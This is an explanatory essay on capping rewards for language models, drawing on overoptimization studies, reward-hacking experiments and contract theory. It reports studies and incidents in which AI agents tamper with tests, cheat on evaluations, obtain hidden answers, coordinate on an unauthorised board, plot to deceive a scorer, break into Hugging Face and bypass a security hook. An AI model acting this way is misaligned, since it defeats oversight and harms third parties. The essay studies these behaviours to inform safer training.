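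Most other research on satisficing in reinforcement learning has different aims. Çiftçi's *Sat-EnQ* (2025) has agents settle for "good enough" early in training so that they can optimise more reliably later. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) aims to save effort in environments too large for an agent to find the best behaviour. Feng, Ma and Zhu's *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2025) judges a learner only by how far its choices fall below a threshold, so exceeding the threshold is not penalised, just as under a cap.

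### When a higher score means a worse answer

Another reason to limit the reward for language models is that high scores can be misleading. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. Training then moves the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly, but those scores are only a proxy for what people want.

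In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how training against an imperfect reward model goes wrong. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained and checked smaller proxy reward models on those labels. When they trained a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

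They related the gold score to d, a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions). They fitted one formula for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one:

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

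The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not overoptimise more. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

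The same problem still occurs in recent training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used the reward model alone, its score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined.

The peak suggests a natural place for a cap, since raising the proxy score past it does more harm than good, but the peak is harder to find. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons.

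### Stopping at a threshold

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied such thresholds in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two proxy rewards. One was for resembling a reference reply, and the other was for matching that reply's intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text measures as a stand-in for true quality. They define a reward's proxy point as the level above which increasing that reward starts to lower quality.

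To find the proxy points, the researchers made ten training runs without limits, fitted a surface to the results and located its highest point. The best pair of thresholds differed from the pair found by considering each proxy alone, because the two proxies were correlated.

They then tried several ways of using the thresholds. Most gave each proxy a weight that rose while its score was below the threshold and fell while it was above. When the weight could not go below zero, a proxy stopped counting once its score was high enough, as with a cap, but the intent score still drifted past its threshold. When the weight could become negative, exceeding the threshold brought a penalty, and both scores settled close to their targets. This version ended training with slightly better quality, and both versions beat ordinary training.

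In both versions, the model's main reward was for staying close to its original behaviour, so it still had a reward to increase after reaching the thresholds. A third version, without that reward, maximised the two proxies while keeping each below its limit. It did less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. When they were 10% too low, quality improved sooner but levelled off at a lower value, and when they were 10% too high, the model overoptimised the proxies and quality suffered. Moskovitz and colleagues also found good thresholds within a single run by adjusting them during training, but the range of possible values was small, so the search may have started near a good answer. All these methods need at least occasional measurements of true quality, which are scarce.

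Later papers have looked for thresholds in larger systems. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a learned reward model, repeats the search several times and keeps the most conservative result. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) includes an algorithm meant to find the point where true performance begins to decline.

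### Rewards that level off

A reward can also level off gradually. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare each response's score r with the score r_ref of a reference response that is already good enough, and train on

log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Well below the reference, this grows almost in step with the raw score. Above it, the reward levels off and never exceeds 0.

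Suppose the reward model predicts that people will prefer response A to the reference 99% of the time and response B 99.9% of the time. With a standard penalty for moving away from the original model, training on the raw scores multiplies the probability of B relative to A by about ten. The transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01, which seems more sensible because the reward model probably can't distinguish between two responses this good.

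Wang and colleagues set the reference for helpfulness by sampling 64 responses to each prompt from the model before this training and estimating the score that 85% of them fell below. For harmlessness they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". Models trained on the transformed scores beat those trained on raw scores at every distance from the starting model, according to two other models that took no part in training. They also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. If the reference is too low, the reward levels off while the responses are still poor, and if it is too high, the transformation does nothing. Fixing the reference at zero for every prompt gave worse results than using no transformation.

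Fu and colleagues compared several ways of limiting the reward. They taught Gemma2-2B, a small open model, to imitate good responses, then trained it with PPO on about 33,000 examples. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), trains on σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. The reference responses come from the model before reinforcement learning. They used ten per prompt by default, but one worked about as well.

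The results below are from one pass through the data. The win rate, adjusted for length, is the percentage of comparisons in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the trained model's response over the starting model's. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored from 0 to 10.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 4.56 | 899 |
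| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Clipped around the running average | 0.0 | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid (Wang and colleagues) | 47.6 | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 | 1,207 |

Training on the raw score ruined the model. When a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compared with one to Las Vegas, a model trained this way on another dataset praised the Caribbean beaches at length and never compared the prices. Clipping did no better, probably because its limits moved with the average, so the ceiling rose with the scores. A fixed ceiling did help, and when Fu and colleagues capped the raw score at values such as 5, lower ceilings gave better win rates.

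These figures overstate PAR's benefit, because a developer watching the raw-score run could have stopped it before it collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise a run's peak win rate. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops.

Much of that benefit seems to come from steadier training rather than a weaker incentive. PPO relies on a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions erratic. GRPO has no critic, and PAR made less difference there. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B with GRPO on another dataset, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 on the raw score and to about 0.62 with PAR, so PAR slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On Qwen3-4B-Base, which never collapsed, the final win rate was slightly lower with PAR, at about 0.81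 against 0.84 for the raw score. GPT-5-nano was the judge in these later runs. Two of the researchers checked 200 of its verdicts from a PPO run and agreed with about three quarters of them.

GRPO's formula may also help explain the weaker effect. Take a group of two responses, with raw scores 4 and 6 points above the reference. PAR turns these into about 0.982 and 0.998. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which widens the gap again, so the two advantages are the same as they would be with the raw scores. A hard cap at 4 would make the rewards identical, and this pair would have no effect on the model. In groups that mix good and bad responses, the shape of PAR's curve still affects the advantages. But once all the responses score highly, a reward that levels off without becoming flat can keep training the model toward higher scores.

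PAR's curve also flattens rather late. In experiments with Gemma2-2B, the reward model's implied preference for a response matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts reasonably well up to about 0.8, but above that a higher score meant little. At 0.8, the curve still has 64% of its maximum slope.

### Penalising what a cap ignores

Several methods from 2026 target bad behaviour directly instead of limiting the reward for success. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained models on coding tasks in which they could rewrite the tests used to grade their work. The models first tried this and failed, then went back to solving the problems, and later learned to rewrite the tests successfully. The remedy measures shortcut-taking from the model's internal activity and lowers the advantage of suspicious attempts before each update. A cap alone would have left those attempts with the same advantage as honest solutions.

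*IR$^3$* (2026) proposes splitting the learned reward into a legitimate part and a part that comes from exploiting flaws, and capping only the second part. A penalty grows when the average of that part exceeds the cap and shrinks when it falls below.

In Baldo and colleagues' method, a language model periodically reads the attempts made during training and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly. A judge then applies these penalties to every attempt. With these penalties, training could continue longer before quality declined, and the final results were better than with the reward model alone. Without them, some habits spread to most responses and to the trained model's written reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score.

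In the example of the eight clean-ups, much depends on what the judge notices. If the cap stays at 100 and the judge catches only the 400 GB attempt and deducts 50 points, the average falls from 92.5 to 86.25. The advantage of the 400 GB attempt, again before the division, drops from +7.5 to −36.25. But the attempts at 120, 150 and 200 GB also deleted other people's data, and their advantage rises from +7.5 to +13.75.

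## Do AI agents overstep when their score already has a maximum?

A coding task graded only pass or fail already has a reward cap, since no solution can score higher than a pass. Many language models learn from such scores, so their behavior directly tests the idea that an agent has no reason to go further once it can't earn more reward.

At least three possible explanations for overstepping when the score has a maximum predict different behaviour. An agent that aims for more than the maximum should keep going after reaching it. An agent that aims only for the maximum, by forbidden means if necessary, should cheat mainly where honest work is likely to fail. An agent that is overeager or repeating a habit should overstep even where this leaves its score unchanged or lowers it.

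### Cheating for a pass

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models in coding environments from Anthropic's own training, where a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. The models learned to cheat, and then behaved badly in evaluations unrelated to coding.

Anthropic has not released Claude's weights or the details of its training, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the result would hold for other models. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, ranging from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters.

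Each attempt earned one point for setting out its reasoning in the required format, and four more if the code also passed the tests. An attempt could therefore earn at most five points, whether it solved the problem or cheated.

Golechha and colleagues chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, solved only about 5% of them. If the trained models did equally well, an honest attempt in the right format would earn 1.2 points on average (1 + 0.05 × 4), compared with 5 for a successful cheat. Most of the reward was available only by cheating, even though the reward was capped. In the earlier example of two clean-up plans, the same kind of cap left little to gain from seizing administrator rights because the honest plan worked 99% of the time.

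The training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, strongly rewards cheating in this situation. Suppose eight attempts at a problem all follow the format, but seven honest ones fail the tests and one passes by cheating. The GRPO formula gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each honest failure −0.38. The figures would be the same if a pass were worth 400 points instead of four, because the formula divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Lowering the maximum on a pass-or-fail task therefore does not weaken the push towards cheating. The push ends only when every attempt in the group passes, and if they all pass by cheating, the reward does not move the model back towards honest attempts.

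In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them under most of the training settings, although the largest did so less consistently. In another, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 artificial news articles, blog posts and research papers that described them. Both Olmo models learned to use the loopholes this way, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the researchers accidentally combined the two versions, all four models learned to use them. The maximum reward was the same throughout, so the results depended on whether a model came across the loophole during training and tried it.

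Nothing here suggests that the models were trying to score above the maximum. Cheating was by far the most likely way to pass, which fits the second explanation, but it could also have become a habit. A small open model that learned a similar trick without any hints later tampered with the tests even on some problems it had solved correctly. Tampering didn't change its reward on those problems, so a pass-or-fail reward could not train the habit away. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their own models may have memorised the three available loopholes rather than developed a general tendency to seek reward.

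### From cheating to other misconduct

Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that spreads from a narrow kind of training to unrelated situations. Golechha and colleagues looked for it with four tests from the Anthropic study. Two consisted of questions, one gave the model a chance to disrupt a monitoring system, and one gave it a chance to frame a colleague. They replaced the original graders with a stricter one because the originals had sometimes counted confused or garbled answers as misaligned.

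The results below, in per cent, are for the models that learned to cheat after training on the artificial documents.

| Model | Two sets of questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5 and 5.5 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5 and 7.5 | 10 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1 and 1.5 | 9 | 25 |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7 and 1.5 | 15 | 15 |

Some of this misconduct had other causes. Golechha and colleagues also trained each model in the same way with the loopholes closed. Olmo 32B behaved significantly worse after learning to cheat than after this honest training. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B, because the honestly trained version had also become more misaligned. For two of the four models, the artificial documents raised the overall misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found in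 their study. The replication therefore supports the claim that reward hacking can lead to other misconduct, but not that it reliably does.

Misconduct seems able to spread from one kind of task to others without any reward. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on examples of insecure code, the model's overall misalignment score rose by about 4 percentage points. If a model can pick up wider misconduct just by imitating bad examples, a reward cap will prevent the spread only if it first prevents the cheating.

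The models' written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what they were trying to do when they cheated. Golechha and colleagues ran some of the training with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Of two Olmo 7B models they compared, the one trained with the higher penalty cheated about as often, but its reasoning much more often described a real attempt to solve the problem. They saw the same pattern in Olmo 32B but had too few runs to be confident that the penalty was the cause.

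A test of different prompts gives some evidence that grading influenced the models' behavior. Telling one badly behaved Olmo 32B model that it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to behave ethically did, as one might expect from a reward-seeking model. However, the samples were small and the test covered only two models.

### Running past a target

A pass-or-fail test can't show whether a model would produce too much, because the score doesn't depend on an amount. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two language models tasks that were scored on amounts. In one, the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. In another, it had to do this for two independent quantities at once.

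After every step, each model read the current levels and its reward as text. The reward was highest at the target and fell on either side, so, unlike a cap, it penalised overshooting. The rewards did not update the models, so the experiment shows how already trained models responded to a bounded goal described to them.

Both models mostly succeeded with one target, but with two they often began well and then pushed one quantity far past its target. One model started taking more at each step than at the one before.

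In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta also report that some trials went well to the end, but a model that began to run away usually did not recover. Sometimes a model also stopped correcting the other quantity when random changes moved it off target, although the model could have managed both.

The two models also did poorly on a task where they had to harvest a resource that regrows. One took too much, which slowed the regrowth, while the other let the resource build up to its maximum and then took too little. On another task, where two goals each had diminishing returns, both models often pursued one goal and ignored the other. A hint that they needed to balance the goals helped a lot, but the models still failed occasionally.

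A desire for more reward can't easily explain the overshooting, because every step past the target lowered the reward. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest several other causes. A model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, so that a few increases in a row lead to more. It may fall back on a habit of maximising from its earlier training, or have trouble keeping track of two goals. They also consider a gradual drift in the model's internal state, perhaps comparable to human stress or boredom. The failures came long before the conversation filled the model's context window, so a lack of space doesn't explain them.

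The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Clearing the record of recent steps once a model begins to move away from the target could begin to do so. A model that had only been copying its own recent steps should then return to the target, while one with a general habit of maximising might not. Both models are also old by current standards, and newer ones may do better.

These models were told clearly how much was enough and still went past it, so changing the shape of the reward again would probably not have helped much. A limit on the action itself, such as a quota that the software enforces, would have worked regardless of why they went too far.

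### Long tasks and impossible ones

Reports from 2026 show similar cheating in far more capable agents. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model obtained hidden material that detailed the expected answer.

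There was so much cheating that the result was almost meaningless. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks, because every recorded attempt at those tasks involved cheating.

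One would expect this of a model that tries to pass and cheats when it can't do so honestly, though the report doesn't break the cheating down by difficulty. METR also believes the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the models may have misunderstood the rules in some of the attempts.

More direct evidence about motives comes from July 2026, when agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' reasoning. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher conducted the investigation. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest of GPT-5.6 Sol.

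Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data from a program by exploiting one particular weakness. Each agent was told that using any other approach would count as failure. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the weakness did not give access to the data, so an honest agent could only fail.

Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and about 1,200 ended up exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without completing the tasks. According to METR, they could have submitted these answers and received a perfect score. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their reasoning shows that they knew this was unethical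 and outside their task.

The agents could have behaved this way even if they wanted only to pass. They believed they had not yet secured the maximum score, so they still had something to gain. Because this was an evaluation, whatever made them care about passing presumably came from earlier training.

One agent reasoned much as the argument for caps predicts. It was over 90% confident that an answer it had obtained by cheating would pass, and it was considering a further attempt to interfere with the scoring. It dropped the plan because it estimated that the attempt could help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%. A pass was the most it could get, so the small chance of improvement was not worth the risk. With an open-ended score, a large enough gain in score could have changed that decision. The cap stopped the agent from cheating again, but only after it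 had already cheated once.

Other agents put their own score at risk to get information for the group. Some believed they had already failed, because they had seen the answer too early and expected the scorer to notice. Agents recruiting for risky experiments took advantage of this, and one told another agent that it had no score left to lose. An agent that expects zero has nothing to lose by misbehaving, as with the all-or-nothing clean-up reward.

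Some agents also helped when they expected no benefit to themselves. One set up an experiment for the others even though it reasoned that the results would arrive after its run had ended. METR attributes the agents' participation partly to a general inclination to help their peers. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this inclination, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. A limit on each agent's own score would do little to prevent misconduct on behalf of others.

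The account of motives is also uncertain because the investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that it made some of the conduct look more innocent than it was. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones and the training that produced those motives.

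### What a cap could change

None of these cases includes a comparison with agents whose score had no maximum. Golechha and colleagues compared training with and without loopholes, but not with and without a cap. The incidents at OpenAI and METR happened under the scoring already in place. An agent with an open-ended score might have cheated just as much and then produced far more than anyone asked for. Existing caps may already be preventing that kind of overstepping, and incident reports would not show it.

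A proper test would train copies of the same model on tasks with the same loopholes. Some copies would be graded pass or fail, while others would get a reward that kept rising with performance, such as the speed of the program they wrote. The researchers would also need to vary how often honest work could earn the maximum, because much of the observed cheating happened on tasks where honest work rarely could.

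For now, a cap could plausibly reduce only two kinds of overstepping: producing output beyond the maximum, and using forbidden means when honest work is reliable and cheating is risky. A cap offers little protection when an agent expects honest work to fail, and it doesn't correct habits, misunderstandings or lapses in following a target.

Overseers could do more to reduce cheating on impossible tasks by rewarding honest failure. If an agent is asked to free more than 60 GB on a server that has only 60 GB of temporary files, it could receive full marks for deleting those files and reporting that there were no more. It would then gain nothing by taking a colleague's files to make up the difference. But somebody would have to check the report, or any agent could earn full marks by claiming that its task was impossible.

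## Why would contract theory recommend fixed pay?

An overseer who gives full marks for an honest report of failure needs a way to know that the report is honest. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party should pay another for delegated work, starts from a similar problem. A principal gives a task to an agent with its own interests but cannot see how the agent carries it out, a problem economists call hidden action. The principal sees only a measure of output, which also depends on luck. In the server example, the overseer is the principal.

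Contract theory concerns promised payments, so its results apply less directly to rewards used in training. The early models mostly favoured tying pay to results. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from the narrow question of performance pay to employees with several duties and to ways of directing them other than pay. The main argument for fixed wages comes from this later work.

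### Paying for results when effort is hidden

The basic trade-off is between incentives and risk. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) models an agent that dislikes effort and is risk averse, meaning that it prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. A fixed wage protects the agent from risk but gives it no reason to work. Pay that depends on the outcome does, but it also makes the agent's income vary with luck, and the principal has to compensate the agent for that risk.

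One of his examples is a repairman whose effort, a, determines the average time before a machine breaks down. Each unit of running time is worth 1 to the owner. A wage w gives the repairman utility of 2√w, and his effort reduces his utility by a². For one weighting of the two parties' interests, an owner who could see the effort would require a = 1 and pay a fixed wage of 1/4. If she can't see it, the best contract pays (1/4 + x/2)² for running time x. The repairman then gets 1/16 if the machine fails at once and about 1.56 if it runs for two units. His effort falls to 1/2, and the weighted sum of the two parties' gains falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

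With one kind of hidden effort, then, a fixed wage is usually a mistake, though Holmstrom mentions some exceptions. If output equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1, any output below the required effort proves that the agent did too little. A flat wage with a heavy penalty for such outcomes then works as well as watching the agent. A fixed wage also works if the agent doesn't mind working up to some limit and the principal wants no more effort than that. The later argument for fixed wages depends on a similar assumption.

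Holmstrom also proves that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off if the contract uses it. In the server example, this seems to favour paying for gigabytes freed, since that figure gives some information about the agent's work. The advice can change when the figures give no information about another important part of the work.

### When pay for one task draws effort from another

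In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom tried to explain why so many employment contracts specify fixed wages. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. Teachers can also inflate the scores themselves. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her pupils the test answers to improve her performance rating.

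In their model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and its personal cost, C, depends on all these efforts. The wage is αx + β, where x is measured output, α is the rate per unit and β is a fixed amount. With only one task, the best rate is

α = B′ / (1 + r C″ σ²)

Here B′ is the value to the principal of a little more effort, r is the agent's risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure. C″ measures how fast the cost of additional effort rises, so an agent with a high C″ responds little to pay. The agent should receive half the value of its extra work if r C″ σ² equals 1, and a tenth if it equals 9. More noise lowers the rate, but no finite amount makes it zero, so noise alone can explain weak incentives but not fixed wages.

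Now add a second task that the principal can't measure at all. If the measure of the first task is perfect and the agent does some of both, the best rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. Each unit of effort added to the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured task by C₁₂/C₂₂ units.

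On the server, deleting files is the measured task and checking whose files they are is the unmeasured one. Suppose an extra hour of deleting is worth 10 to the overseer and an extra hour of checking is worth 15. If each extra hour of deleting takes 40 minutes away from checking, the best pay rate for deleting is 10 − 15 × 2/3 = 0, even though the overseer can measure deletion perfectly. If it takes away only 30 minutes, the best rate is 2.5. If it takes away the full hour, the best rate is −5, so the overseer should charge the agent for deleting. An agent that can easily hide some of its output would avoid such a charge, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the best rate can then be zero.

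The two tasks don't always compete. If deleting files made it easier for the agent to check the rest, the ratio would be negative and the best rate would be above 10. The argument for fixed pay therefore depends on whether care and output draw on the same limited effort. An overseer would have to establish that for the specific job.

### The conditions for a fixed wage

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. A fixed wage is best under these conditions:

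1. The agent's cost depends only on its total effort, so an hour on one task costs it the same as an hour on the other.
2. The agent does some work without incentive pay. It is content to work up to a certain total and needs an inducement only to go beyond it.
3. More effort on either task benefits the principal, but the job is worthless if the agent neglects the unmeasured task entirely.
4. The measure reflects only the measured task, and any incentive pay is proportional to it.
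5. When the agent is indifferent between ways of dividing its effort, it follows the principal's instructions.

The result holds even if the agent doesn't mind risk. To see why, suppose a server agent will willingly work for 10 hours and can delete 20 GB an hour. Let the job's value to the overseer be 20 times the square root of (hours deleting × hours checking), and let the agent's disutility from working T hours be (T − 10)²/2. The overseer tells the agent to spend half its time deleting and half checking.

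| Pay per GB | Hours deleting | Hours checking | GB deleted | Value to overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (fixed wage) | 5 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10.2 | 0 | 204 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 0 | 240 | 0 |

With a fixed wage, the agent gains nothing by favouring either task, so it divides its time as instructed. With a payment of 0.01 per GB, each hour of checking costs it 0.20 in lost pay, so it stops checking altogether. It stops completely because an hour of one task is a perfect substitute for an hour of the other. If checking became harder to give up as the agent did less of it, a small payment would only reduce the time it spent checking.

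The second condition matters most. An agent that dislikes even the first hour of work would take the fixed wage and do nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that economists usually assume such an agent, because how much work the agent would do unpaid makes no difference in models with one task, though it can matter a great deal with several. A trained AI system's work without incentive pay would have to come from habits or aims it learned in training.

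The fifth condition is also demanding. A flat reward leaves an agent indifferent between cleaning up the server and wiping it, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an indifferent agent will do what the principal prefers. But a fixed wage removes only the incentive that the overseer created, so if the server agent had even a slight liking of its own for freeing disk space, equivalent to 0.01 per GB, it would still behave as in the third row of the table.

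Holmstrom and Milgrom consider only pay proportional to measured output, so they don't compare a fixed wage with a cap. In this example, a cap at exactly 100 GB would work as well as a fixed wage. Paid 0.10 per GB, the agent would delete for five hours to reach the cap and then be willing to spend the other five hours checking. With a cap at 150 GB, it would delete for 7.5 hours and check for 2.5, and the value to the overseer would fall to about 87. With a cap at 200 GB, it would not check at all. A cap can match a fixed wage here only if the overseer knows how much honest work there is to do.

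### Who bears the loss

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to agents who work with valuable property, such as a machine or a shop. Changes in the property's value are hard to measure, so pay for output can lead an agent to neglect or misuse it. If the principal owns the property, and producing output while looking after it is worth more than doing either alone, they find that a fixed wage is always best. An agent who owns the property bears the loss from neglect. When agent ownership is worth choosing, it comes with strong pay for output, because otherwise the agent may be too cautious with the property.

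They illustrate this with fast-food chains around 1990. Franchise holders paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. A server agent is like the managers because the files it might destroy belong to other people. It can't be made the owner of those files, so on this reasoning its pay should not depend on gigabytes.

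The job could also be divided between two agents. One would earn a fixed wage for checking the files and marking those that are safe to delete, and the other would delete only marked files and be paid by the gigabyte. In a model with two identical agents and many small tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one agent should do the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other, with stronger incentives, should do the rest. They acknowledge that an employer can't always separate speed from quality in this way. On the server, the permissions would also have to stop the second agent from deleting unmarked files, and that agent would still gain if it could persuade the first to mark more.

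### Limiting what the agent may do

Besides pay, Holmstrom and Milgrom study the principal's power to forbid activities. They assume that banning an activity is easier than rationing it. For example, an office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls more easily than a rule limiting them to 2% of working hours.

Suppose an employee's work is worth 10 an hour to the employer, and t hours of a private activity are worth 12t − t² to the employee. In the model, the employee's total hours depend on the rate of pay but not on which activities the employer allows, so each hour of the private activity is one hour less of work for the employer.

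On a fixed wage, the employee spends six hours on the activity, stopping when more of it would add nothing. The activity is then worth 36 to the employee but displaces work worth 60, so the employer should ban it. With a commission of 9 an hour, the employee stops after an hour and a half. The activity is then worth 15.75 and displaces work worth 15, so the employer should allow it. A ban is worthwhile only when the commission is below 8 an hour.

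Bans and weak incentives go together because a principal who can't use a commission to draw the agent back to its main task has to ban the alternatives instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore predict that a salesperson on commission will have more freedom during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. They interpret the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. The principal may even have to ban an activity that is worth a lot in small amounts, if the agent would spend too long on it.

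For an AI agent, the obvious counterpart is access. An overseer who gives a fixed reward for the clean-up should also restrict the agent to the folders that hold temporary files and keep administrator passwords out of its reach. In this model, a fixed reward works poorly with wide permissions, because if anything else on the server attracts the agent, the reward gives it no incentive to return to the clean-up.

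The banned activities in the model are distractions from the principal's task. Using a colleague's login is different, since it might help the agent finish. Pay for output would give the agent a reason to get around the ban, while a fixed wage would not, so the ban and the fixed wage still support each other, but for a different reason than in the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that bans hold. A software restriction may not hold, as when the coding agent renamed git to get past a security hook, and an agent that can break a ban needs some other reason to respect it.

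### A wage the agent can lose

A fixed wage gives the agent no extra pay for taking an administrator's password. But the agent may want the password for its own purposes, and a wage it receives regardless of its conduct does not discourage it from taking the password.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered this problem for officials who might take bribes. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2014), in *Corruption Dynamics*, summarise their argument that a principal with some chance of detecting and dismissing corrupt officials can pay them more than they would earn elsewhere. An official who takes a bribe then risks losing that premium, or a pension.

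In a single period, let g be what misconduct is worth to the agent, p the probability that the overseer detects it, and W the wage premium that the agent loses if it is caught. An honest agent gets W. An agent that misbehaves gets g for certain and keeps the premium with probability 1 − p, so it expects g + (1 − p)W. Honesty is at least as good when

W ≥ g/p

If g is 100 and p is 0.2, the premium must be at least 500. At 500, the agent expects 100 + 0.8 × 500 = 500 from misconduct, the same as from honesty. Olken (2017), in *Corruption*, uses a version in which an official who is caught also loses the bribe, so the required premium is g(1 − p)/p, or 400 in this example.

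Both formulas assume that the agent cares only about its average payoff. A risk-averse agent would need a smaller premium, because misconduct would make its payoff uncertain. Mistakes by the overseer raise the required premium. If an honest agent also has a 5% chance of losing its premium through a false accusation, good conduct improves its chance of keeping the money by only 15 percentage points, and the premium must rise to about 667.

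This pay depends on the agent's conduct but not on its output. The server agent gets the same 500 whether it frees 60 GB or 100 GB, and loses it if the overseer catches it using the password. Suppose the password is worth 100 to the agent for its own purposes and would also let it delete another 40 GB. If the overseer added one point per GB to the wage, and the agent kept those points even when caught, misconduct would be worth 140 and the premium would have to be 700. Keeping the wage independent of output lowers the value of misconduct to 100, and the risk of losing the premium is then enough to deter it.

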